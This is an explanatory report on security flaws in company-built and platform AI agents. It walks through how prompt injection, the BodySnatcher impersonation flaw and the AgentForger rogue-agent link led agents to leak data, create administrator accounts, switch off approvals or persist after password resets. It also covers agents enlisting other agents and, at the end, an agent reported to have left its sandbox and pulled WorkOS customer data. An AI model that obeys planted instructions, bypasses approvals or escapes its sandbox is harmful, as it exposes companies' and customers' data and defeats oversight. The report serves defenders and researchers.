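Some of the test agents had careless settings, such as Tenable's editable price. But a builder using Agentforce could hardly have known that one of Salesforce's trusted domains had expired, or that its address check contained a mistake. A builder can influence how much data there is to steal. Poireault reports that Zenity's researchers also stressed that the pattern behind SalesBleed is not unique to Agentforce.

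"Zero-click" also covers different situations. Zenity's replica acted as soon as the email arrived, at any hour, with no employee present to notice a problem. In the Agentforce cases, an employee first had to ask about the planted lead. Employees ask about leads every day, so this requirement does little to prevent an attack, and training them not to click on suspicious links would not help. However, the employee who asked might have noticed an odd answer.

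### The same weakness in ready-made assistants

Similar leaks have affected Microsoft's own assistants, so inexperienced builders are not the root of the problem. In January 2025 Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, and Microsoft had released a fix by June, according to Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, which exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes. Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. This disagreement is a reason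 not to read too much into any single severity score. Varonis also found CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory; Microsoft had patched it by August, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The latest case, ReLeak, is research, although Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, makes it sound like a real attack, calling it a "campaign" to steal data from victims. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published the findings for Cato AI Labs on 3 December, and Cato knows of no use by attackers. An unread email could make Copilot leak data if a user's request led it to retrieve the message. Microsoft closed ReLeak's three attack routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft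 365 Copilot* (2026) reports. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, attributes EchoLeak to the same team and quotes its verdict that "too little progress has been made" since.

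## What happens when the platform itself has a security flaw?

A company can lose control of its agents even if none of its builders made a mistake. The platform's software controls who may talk to an agent, whose authority the agent uses and who may create new agents. An error in any of these controls can let an outsider act as an employee. In 2026 researchers reported one such flaw in ServiceNow and another in ChatGPT Workspace Agents. A related finding from November 2025 concerned ServiceNow settings that the company says work as intended.

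With both flaws, the platform passed the attacker's instructions to the model as if an employee had written them, so even a model that never confused data with instructions would have followed them.

### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows conversation paths that a developer sets in advance. Companies connect it to Slack or Teams so that staff can order a laptop or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. The connected service first proves its identity with a secret, which works like a password, and the platform then matches the person chatting to a ServiceNow account.

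Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that two security checks were weak in the new connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. Every customer's system came with the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against all of them. The platform then accepted an email address as proof of who was chatting, without asking for a second proof such as a code from an authenticator app. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher, and MITRE (2026) lists it as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

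Costello considered the risk from this impersonation alone "relatively minimal". An outsider could have messaged the IT help desk in an administrator's name, perhaps asking for a new account. But any reply would have gone to an address the outsider did not control, so the trick would have worked only if the help desk acted on a single message.

AI agents made the same flaw far more dangerous. Costello discovered that the chatbot had an internal path for running them. A user with permission, or anyone impersonating that user, could run an agent that was switched on, even if it had not been deployed to a chat channel. Administrators generally believed that nobody could run an agent before it was deployed this way, except in testing.

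ServiceNow had also supplied every customer of its AI application with sample agents. One of them could create records in any table of the customer's database, including the tables that hold user accounts and administrator roles. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider with no login posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new account with administrator rights. The outsider could then log in and reach almost anything the customer kept on ServiceNow.

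The sample agent was set to ask for confirmation before each change, but it asked the user in the conversation, and the attacker, who was posing as that user, could simply agree. Human approval, which Salesforce relied on in its Slack fix for SalesBleed, therefore depends on the platform correctly identifying the person who gives it. The rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges depends on this too. Here the platform would have applied that rule to the impersonated user instead of the attacker.

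AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. By 30 October ServiceNow had replaced the shared secret, removed the record-management agent and emailed its customers. The public CVE entry followed on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow updated "the majority of hosted instances" on 30 October, according to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run the software themselves received updates to install. Some hosted customers with unusual configurations did too, which makes AppOmni's claim that customers in ServiceNow's cloud didn't need to take any action slightly too broad.

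In the CVE entry, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation as of 14 January 2026. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date, in an article that also promotes its product for monitoring ServiceNow agents. That ranking is hard to check, but the high severity score came from ServiceNow. ServiceNow's description in the entry covers the impersonation but not the sample agent. An administrator who read only that description would know to install the update, but would have no reason to check which other powerful agents were switched on.

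### AgentForger

An employee normally builds a ChatGPT Workspace Agent by chatting with OpenAI's agent builder, then checks the set-up, the approvals and a test run before publishing it. In June 2026, Zenity Labs reported that one click on a crafted link could replace all of these steps. The link passed the attacker's instructions to the builder, which began following them as soon as the page opened in the employee's browser.

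AgentForger is named after cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious link makes a browser send an unwanted request to a site where the victim is logged in. Such a request might change a setting or make a payment. In this case, it produced a working agent that belonged to the employee but followed the attacker's instructions.

The attack worked only on someone who was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one app, such as Outlook or Google Drive. The new agent reused existing connections, so ChatGPT showed no consent screen that might have alerted the employee. The builder also let the same instructions switch off the approval required by default for actions such as sending email. Even the test run acted on the employee's real accounts. The researchers started from one of OpenAI's ready-made templates, which, according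 to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, produced a more powerful and flexible agent than other templates would have.

In the demonstration, the agent checked the employee's inbox every five minutes for new instructions and emailed the results to the researchers. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the information the agent found included staff pay data and a database password that someone had posted in Slack. The agent also messaged colleagues in the employee's name and directed them to a login page that the researchers controlled.

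Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says that any organisation using Workspace Agents with connected apps was exposed until the fix. The flaw did affect all of these organisations, but each attack still needed a suitable employee to click.

#### Why a password reset would not remove the agent

When an attacker steals an employee's password, the IT department usually locks the attacker out by resetting the password and ending the employee's open sessions. An agent created through AgentForger did not need the password. It was a separate item in the company's ChatGPT workspace, with its own schedule. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that these agents run in the cloud and can keep working while their users are away.

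The agent reached email and files through OAuth grants, which are standing permissions that let one service act in another on a user's behalf. A user creates a grant by clicking "allow". Resetting the employee's ChatGPT password would delete neither the agent nor these grants. Some services cancel grants when the user changes the password for that service, so a new email password might cut the agent off from email. The agent would still exist and could still use its other connections.

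An administrator would have to find and delete the agent, then revoke the connections it had used. Any passwords that the agent had read, or that colleagues had entered on a false login page, would also need changing. SecurityWeek calls the agent invisible, but Zenity says it would appear in an inventory of the company's agents, along with its instructions and schedule. The employee would probably never notice the agent, but an administrator who reviewed that inventory could.

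Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the feature that let links pass instructions to the builder, and Zenity published its findings on 23 July. Zenity has found no evidence that attackers used AgentForger, and it would have had a commercial reason to publicise a real attack. However, OpenAI is better able to check, because it can search its records for agents created this way.

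Zenity blames two design choices, and the reported fix addresses only one, the link that ran automatically. The other let plain-language instructions change an agent's approvals and schedule, which also makes it easy for people without technical training to build agents. Requiring a separate confirmation outside the conversation whenever approvals are about to be switched off would add one click for an honest builder.

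### Agents that enlist other agents

Costello's earlier finding about ServiceNow concerned agents that pass work to one another. An agent that cannot finish a task alone can find another agent with the right tools. ServiceNow's default settings met all three conditions that AppOmni lists for this to happen. The default language model supported the feature, agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to its team.

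Costello tested two ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other was the record-management agent that later featured in BodySnatcher. Costello created an ordinary user account that could submit tickets but not read other people's, and used it to submit a ticket with instructions hidden in the description. When the administrator had the first agent process this ticket, it called on the record-management agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

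The access controls had stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket. But by default the agents ran with the privileges of whoever had started them, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to grant a user administrator rights and send company data out by email.

This makes it harder for builders to judge their own agents. Someone who builds a ticket summariser may check it against Willison's three conditions for data theft and correctly conclude that it has no tool for sending anything out. But if another agent on the team can send email, the summariser can get that agent to send one. The builder would have to know about every other agent on the team, including those that colleagues add later.

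ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow did not plan to change the system. The company has a reasonable case, because cooperation between agents is a selling point and customers can change the settings that Costello exploited. Costello also told The Hacker News, in *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and described it as expected behaviour under certain default settings.

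But AppOmni says the automatic grouping often happens without users realising it. People will see the warning in the documentation only if they look for it, and a builder who has just published a summariser has little reason to read about teams. Because ServiceNow issued no patch, every customer has to find the settings and decide whether to change them.

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads strangers' text cannot call on one that changes records. It also recommends human approval for any tool that alters data or sends email. Approval is more useful here than in BodySnatcher because the approval request goes to the real administrator, who may wonder why categorising one ticket requires editing another. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not an incident. The Index found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's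 agents.

One agent can also endanger others on platforms besides ServiceNow. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that on a Google agent platform, one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

### Why convenient defaults spread the damage

All three findings involve features that save somebody a step. Costello thinks ServiceNow probably accepted email addresses as identification to make the chat seamless for users. Automatic teams save administrators from deciding which agents should cooperate, and a link that starts the agent builder saves employees some typing. A careless default exposes every customer who keeps it, not just the one company that a builder's careless choice usually exposes. BodySnatcher's shared secret was worse, because an attacker who learned it once could target any customer with the affected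 connections.

Sample agents carry a similar risk. A vendor wants them to be useful in any company, so it tends to give them general powers, such as creating any kind of record. An agent built for one job needs far fewer. ServiceNow's record-management agent was also identical for every customer, so an attack developed against one would have worked against others.

That agent was also dangerous even if nobody at the company was using it, because it was switched on. AgentForger instead exploited old app connections that employees had set up for another purpose and might have forgotten. An employee who connected Google Drive in April to summarise one report could still have had that connection open in June.

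### What customers can do, and what only the vendor can

Only ServiceNow could replace a secret that it had installed for all its customers, and only OpenAI could change what a ChatGPT link could do. Both acted within a week of hearing about the flaw. Vendors are also the only ones who can check all their customers for signs that someone used a flaw before it was fixed. A company that hosts its own software has to install the updates itself, and until it does, attackers can use the published details of a flaw against it.

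Customers can limit how much an unknown flaw would expose. ServiceNow's management console flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days, and an administrator can switch off sample agents that nobody uses. Doing so would have blocked the route Costello demonstrated, though an attacker might have found another powerful agent still running. AppOmni says that requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. ServiceNow lets customers require one, but someone must also make sure that the script behind the setting performs the check. Withholding Workspace Agents from staff who had no use for them would have reduced the number of people an attacker could target through AgentForger.

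Most of this work falls to administrators. The sales manager who built the order-enquiry agent could disconnect unused apps and delete old experiments, but probably could not see the company's sample agents, let alone change how the platform identifies people.

More flaws are likely. *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported three with the maximum severity score in August. In September ServiceNow disclosed five more, and Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026) notes that attackers could exploit two of them without logging in. In June, according to *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026), someone had apparently used another ServiceNow flaw to reach customers' data. These are conventional software faults, such as SQL injection and missing permission checks, and they would matter without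 any AI. An agent can make such faults more serious, as happened with BodySnatcher, a conventional fault that became critical because it gave access to a powerful agent that was switched on.

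## How do employees set up agents in practice, and what do they get wrong?

Most of the leaks and flaws described so far come from agents that researchers built or attacked in tests. There is less evidence about the agents employees run. Most of that evidence comes from companies that sell agent platforms or security products, and it gives a clearer picture of how many agents exist than of how many are unsafe.

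### How many agents companies have

Nudge Security sells software that lists each agent's permissions and connections and prompts employees to explain what the agent is for, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This lets the company count agents in its customers' systems instead of asking people to estimate. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the company's November 2026 report, which uses anonymised data from those customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms. More than half of these organisations had agents on two or more platforms, so their security teams had more than one set of controls to check.

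These counts describe Nudge's customers, who may differ from other companies. They also mix business users' agents with programmers' agents, because Cursor, a coding tool, was one of the platforms where agents were commonly found. The others included Atlassian Rovo, Zapier and ChatGPT, but not Copilot Studio.

Nudge does not quantify its most important finding for security, which is that agents often use an OAuth grant or API key (a password for software) belonging to the employee who set them up, although some platforms give an agent its own account. At the furniture wholesaler in Markovic's example, an agent that a sales manager builds in a CRM could reach whatever the manager can reach. The logs would list the agent's searches under the manager's name, so an investigator could not easily tell them from the manager's own. If the manager moved to purchasing, the agent might keep its old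 access to sales data.

Nudge says agents "often" run on one employee's login but doesn't give a share. The nearest figure comes from Okta, which sells identity management. Its survey of security chiefs, *Global CISO Insights 2026*, found that 21% of organisations use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions for agents. That is a related shortcut, but the figure doesn't measure how many agents run on one employee's login.

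Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) has the broadest count, reporting that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage records for Copilot Studio and Agent Builder over the last 28 days of November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had dealt with a user, or run by itself, at least once in that time, so a company with a single agent that answered one question would be included. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much these companies rely on the agents.

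Microsoft also says that non-technical employees created many of these agents. This is plausible, but the usage records identify the tool used to make an agent, not its maker's training. Microsoft's figure that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents for work comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, so it cannot directly measure what employees in general do.

### What security chiefs say they cannot see

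Nokod, which sells security software for applications and agents that business users build, surveyed 200 security chiefs at large companies. Its report, *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026), says in its headline that security teams see only 44% of the "Apps, Agents, and Automations Built By Business Users". That figure covers ordinary workflows and simple applications as well as agents, and the report gives no separate figure for agents. It later gives the same 44% as the share of "AI tools currently handling sensitive company and user data", which is a different quantity.

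The survey also found that over 80% of security teams lacked "full visibility" into what business users had built. Full visibility is a demanding standard, since a team that knew about 95% of the tools would still lack it. And a security chief who estimates the share of tools the team can't see has to guess the total number.

Respondents were better placed to answer questions about their own plans and budgets. Two-thirds of the organisations had already budgeted for securing business-built tools, and 90% of security leaders expected to have policies for these tools by the end of 2026. More than half agreed that business users were building applications that support critical processes. Nokod reports an average of four business builders for every professional developer, and ten in some organisations.

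The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance reports a similar survey result in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). But security vendors sometimes pay for the Alliance's research too. The Alliance discloses that Zenity financed one of its surveys, of 445 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025, and helped write the questions. Many security teams probably don't know about all the agents in their companies, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

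### Ten risky settings in Copilot Studio

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a list of ten common ways builders misconfigure Copilot Studio agents. They say they have repeatedly seen these problems in real companies, but give no rates. Microsoft could probably calculate some rates, because it already counts active agents and the researchers supply a database query for finding each problem. The queries run in Defender, a security product Microsoft also sells.

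A setting on the list is not always a mistake. For example, an agent that tells the public a shop's opening hours does not need a sign-in. The researchers therefore advise security teams to ask an agent's owner whether a setting is intentional before changing it.

#### Exposure

Suppose the wholesaler's warehouse and accounts staff also get questions about deliveries. The sales manager can share the order-enquiry agent with the whole company in one step, whereas choosing the right groups means finding out who belongs to them. If the manager shares it with everyone, any employee could ask it about any customer, because the agent searches the CRM with the manager's access.

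The manager might next want a chat version for the company's website. Customers have no company accounts, so the manager chooses "No authentication". Anyone with the link can then question an agent that can open every customer's record. Builders also switch off sign-in for a test and forget to restore it, or assume it is optional. According to a revised version of the list, to which Microsoft's Copilot Studio team contributed, builders who choose "No authentication" see a warning while designing the agent and another when they publish it.

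#### Dangerous actions

Customers want to know where their furniture is, but the delivery firm may have no ready-made connector. The manager finds a sample web request on the firm's help pages and copies it into the agent. A connector has built-in checks and limits, which a direct web request can bypass. The copied sample may also use an unencrypted address. If a builder uses a direct request for a service that does have a connector, the agent may bypass the rules administrators set for that connector.

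The manager kept the default setting, which lets the model fill in the email's recipient, and the test replies all went to the right person. Microsoft's queries would flag the agent for this setting and for writing to addresses outside the company. Microsoft advises allowing only approved domains or fixed recipients, and avoiding letting the model choose. Like OpenAI's domain limits, this advice doesn't suit an agent that has to write to customers.

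Microsoft also warns about agents that let the model choose its own steps but have no instructions describing their purpose. The order-enquiry agent avoids this problem because the manager began by describing the job. A colleague who connects the CRM to a blank agent just to try it out might leave the instructions empty.

#### Secrets and borrowed credentials

The delivery firm requires an API key to answer requests. The obvious place to put the key is in the request, beside the web address. Anyone who can view the agent's design may then be able to read the key, and the company's usual process for replacing old keys will not cover it. Microsoft provides a separate store for such secrets, but a sales manager is unlikely to have heard of it.

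The list also includes agents that run on the builder's credentials, but Microsoft's explanation of this is confusing. According to the revised version, tools use the end user's login by default, and builders see a warning if they switch to their own. Yet it also says builders may use their own login because this is "the default setting of certain tools". Both could be true if the default varies by tool. The manager had no real choice, because the email trigger needed the builder's login.

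#### Neglect

In January the manager copies the agent to handle questions about a clearance sale. By March nobody uses the copy, but it is still published, so it responds if someone calls it and can still use the manager's login. Microsoft's queries search for published agents unused for 30 days and drafts unchanged for 30 days.

Copying an agent can also copy tools that the new agent does not need. Microsoft singles out tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to other software. Builders sometimes leave these tools connected after they no longer need them.

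If the manager leaves the company, the agent becomes what Microsoft calls an orphan. It may keep answering customers with nobody to notice if the delivery terms change or its replies become odd. Administrators can look for orphaned agents in an inventory, but the manager who understood this one is no longer there to explain it.

Even a very simple agent can combine several of these settings. Microsoft describes a hypothetical help-desk agent that a support employee connects to a company database through an MCP tool. The employee turns off sign-in, reasoning that only colleagues will use the agent. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten problems in this agent, though the researchers don't list which. They say security teams rarely get an alert when an agent like this goes live.

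### Is inexperience to blame?

MSSP Alert's commentary *Citizen developers are becoming a security problem* is less critical of builders than its title, which states a common view. It argues that most builders are solving legitimate problems, and that security teams still organise their checks around software made by engineers. It offers no data on either point.

No published study appears to have given security specialists and business users the same low-code platform and compared the agents they built. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people supervise agents and decide what to let them do.

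People without technical training approve more agent actions than they should. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately approved 40% of the overreaching actions. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. But about a third let the assistant read private messages, and a similar share let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

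Another group in the experiment first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, they set 114 to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant then asked to take actions outside its task, participants approved two-thirds of the requests. Nothing real was at stake, so they may have approved more readily than they would at work. Even so, an approval step like OpenAI's "Always ask" may protect less than a builder expects.

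People also tend to share more data with AI assistants than a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share, and warned them that it might request data it did not need. Even so, 97% shared unneeded data at least once. Participants shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task required it, and 38% of the time even when they correctly thought it did not. People who were more familiar with AI tended to share more, so experience of using AI does not replace security training.

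Neither study included a specialist group, but research on software professionals suggests that they have some of the same habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, most of whom had seen AI agents ask for permission. Fewer than half of those who answered the permission questions said they read such requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were describing their own behaviour and probably overstated how careful they were.

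Professionals can also misjudge what an agent can do. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a developer who was alarmed to discover during a coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) found that students were most confident beforehand about deciding whether to approve an agent's skills, the add-ons that give it new abilities. It suggests that this confidence came from reviewing traditional software and did not mean they were well prepared. The class was small, so this finding is tentative.

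*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared technical experts with other people as users of agents, rather than as builders. Its 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. IT and technical experts were often easier to deceive than others, apparently because they concentrated on how the agent was working and trusted what it produced. Participants with a sceptical "security mindset" noticed attacks at a 39.5% higher rate. Spotting a compromised agent is a different skill from configuring a safe one, but the result counts against the idea that general technical knowledge is enough.

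Some evidence does suggest that expertise helps. Among the professionals whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% would refuse it access to email or other personal information. The sales manager, by contrast, gave the order-enquiry agent access to both customer records and email while setting it up. Several developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* restricted their agents' permissions without any guidance from their employers. They knew to look for such controls, but a business user might not. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an experiment by Feldman and Anderson in which even minimal computer science training improved people's prompts and the resulting code, but the participants were writing programs, not configuring agents.

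Practitioners' professional instincts can also mislead them. Of the practitioners, 98% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds. Read-only access helps prevent accidental damage to files, but it still lets an agent take in planted instructions and the data an attacker wants.

### How platform design misleads experts too

The rival explanation is that platforms make unsafe choices easy, or unavoidable, for everyone. Microsoft's ten problems suggest that each explanation is partly right. A trained developer would probably know better than to paste an API key into a request. But a security specialist who wanted an agent to answer email overnight would have had to use the same trigger, which ran only on the builder's credentials. Experts also leave agents without an owner when they change jobs.

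Professional teams have made similar choices. McKinsey and Microsoft apparently did not think the open-inbox agent that Zenity later copied was too risky to show in public. ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams automatically, so lack of training can't explain the grouping when users never saw that they had a choice.

Better-informed users may not have good options either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial products often leave users to choose between approving actions one by one and letting a model decide, with limited control over how it decides. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents should be secure by default and that security "should not depend on user expertise". This is a design principle for platforms, and the paper does not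 measure how often experts and beginners make mistakes.

Employers may also be at fault. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 65% of executives considered their organisation's AI policies "very clear", while 57% of knowledge workers found them unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Even a trained sales manager may break the rule on connecting customer data if they cannot find it. Business users' agents may also not get the review that professional software normally gets, so if a future study found more errors in them, inexperience might be only part of the reason.

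Inexperience probably explains some errors, such as exposed keys, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause. Safer defaults would help more people than a training course because they also reach builders who never attend one.

Warnings are a weaker remedy, though Copilot Studio relies on them for several of the ten problems. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, perhaps by making it look transparent. The warnings that worked interrupted people and made it easy to check what was wrong. Copilot Studio warns builders when they switch a tool to their own credentials and again when they publish. Microsoft could measure how well these warnings work by counting the builders who then choose another setting, but no such count appears to be public.

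## How much real harm has been recorded?

Attackers have stolen company data through an AI sales tool and broken into low-code automation platforms. In the best-documented cases, they used stolen access tokens and ordinary software flaws, not prompt injection. There is little sign so far that criminals have used the attacks researchers demonstrated on Copilot Studio, Agentforce, ServiceNow and ChatGPT.

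### Have attackers used the demonstrated methods?

BodySnatcher and AgentForger had no known victims when researchers disclosed them. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of real attacks using BodySnatcher, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* mentions no detected abuse of AgentForger.

According to MITRE's entry for ShareLeak, CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 24 January 2026, and Microsoft's severity rating classed exploit code as unproven. CISA's assessment could not cover copycat attacks after Capsule published its findings in April, but Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer by then, so copycats had nothing to attack. Someone could still have found the flaw independently before the fix.

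The other findings, including Zenity's replica, Tenable's booking agent, SalesBleed and Costello's work on ServiceNow's agent teams, come from researchers' own tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak as a flaw that "could have allowed" theft. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes a demonstration of PipeLeak in which one form submission made Agentforce email out many lead records.

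#### The OECD's incident monitor

One public source describes some of these demonstrations as real attacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. AI writes the monitor's summaries and its reasons for classing an event as an incident, which involves actual harm, or only as a hazard. The entry on ShareLeak and PipeLeak, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, states that the flaws "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and that data leaked "despite patches and safety mechanisms".

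CSO Online's account, which draws on material Capsule shared before publication, does not support this and mentions no victims. In Capsule's test of ShareLeak, the agent emailed out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers even though Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged suspicious behaviour. The monitor's text may be a garbled version of that detail. Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule reported it, so the test did not show data leaking despite a patch.

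Other entries contain similar reasoning errors. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) argues that an exploit "was demonstrated and could have been used maliciously, indicating realized harm". OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that researchers at the security company Radware found a flaw, then adds that "incidents of data theft had already occurred", without naming a victim. The monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but anyone who counts its entries to measure harm will count some laboratory tests as thefts.

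### The Salesloft Drift breach

The closest large real case happened in August 2025 and involved Drift, an AI chat tool that companies use to keep track of their dealings with customers. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Companies typically connected Drift to Salesforce, and each connection used an OAuth grant, which gives the connected service a token, a string of characters that it uses instead of a password. Drift's systems therefore held tokens for many companies' customer databases.

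The attackers first got into a Salesloft account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and had access to it from March to June 2025, according to The Record. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. They then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account when it published these findings in September.

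From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export data from companies' Salesforce systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the investigation, lists support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities among the records the attackers queried. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and for access keys to other cloud services, which Google's investigators concluded were their main aim. Support cases can contain passwords if customers or support staff have pasted them in.

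On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Eight days later, Google's investigators found that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token they had connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

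Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure includes organisations that the attackers could have reached but may not have stolen from. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025). This count leaves out any victim that kept quiet or had not finished checking.

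The attackers used the tokens directly, so the breach did not involve prompt injection of Drift's model. It also did not involve agents built by customers' staff. The attack would have worked equally well if Drift had been a calendar tool with the same access. Salesforce's core platform had no flaw, and it accepted the tokens because customers had authorised them.

The case does show that a company with strong passwords and careful staff can still lose its customer data through a standing grant, because the token that opens its database is on a supplier's server. One theft from that supplier gave the attackers access to hundreds of companies. Markovic reports that grants stay in place until someone revokes them, often long after an employee has stopped using the tool. If the furniture wholesaler's sales manager stopped using the order-enquiry agent but left its connections in place, anyone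 who stole the tokens could still read the CRM.

The breach also shows the value of narrow grants and separate identities. The attackers could read email only in accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not in the company's other accounts. Investigators could also search Salesforce's logs for the Drift app's activity. The activity of an agent that runs on the manager's own login would be harder to trace.

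### Attacks on low-code automation platforms

Attackers have also broken into the software that runs automated workflows. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that on 11 March 2026 CISA added a flaw in n8n, an open-source platform for building workflows, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix it. The flaw lets someone who can edit workflows run any code on the server with n8n's privileges, which could let them read sensitive data or change other people's workflows.

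An attacker needs a login to use this flaw, but that is less of an obstacle in a company where many employees have building rights. For organisations that could not update at once, NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* suggests letting only "fully trusted users" create and edit workflows. This would temporarily remove the access that makes a low-code platform useful to ordinary staff.

Attackers can exploit a flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, without logging in. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that they were using it to run their own code on other people's servers. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) covers these attacks and others on Rails, a framework for building websites, and describes attempts to find credentials and control machines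 remotely. In November, attackers exploited a critical flaw in Node-RED, another low-code automation tool. Arghire (2026), in *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, reports that they tried to install software including web shells, which let an intruder control a server through a web page, and a bot for Linux computers.

These attacks are confirmed, but that does not establish how much damage they did. An intruder who installs a bot may want only the server's computing power, not access to the company's workflows. All three cases involve conventional software faults, which attackers can exploit without prompting the model.

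Organisations can run n8n, Langflow and Node-RED on their own servers, where an old version may stay in use for months. The developers of n8n released a fix in December 2025, about three months before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue.

### Damage without an attacker

In October 2026 an AI agent took customer records from WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers, apparently without anyone intending it to. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing an agent designed to find ways into computer systems. According to WorkOS, the researcher said the agent left its isolated test environment and got into one of WorkOS's internal sales tools.

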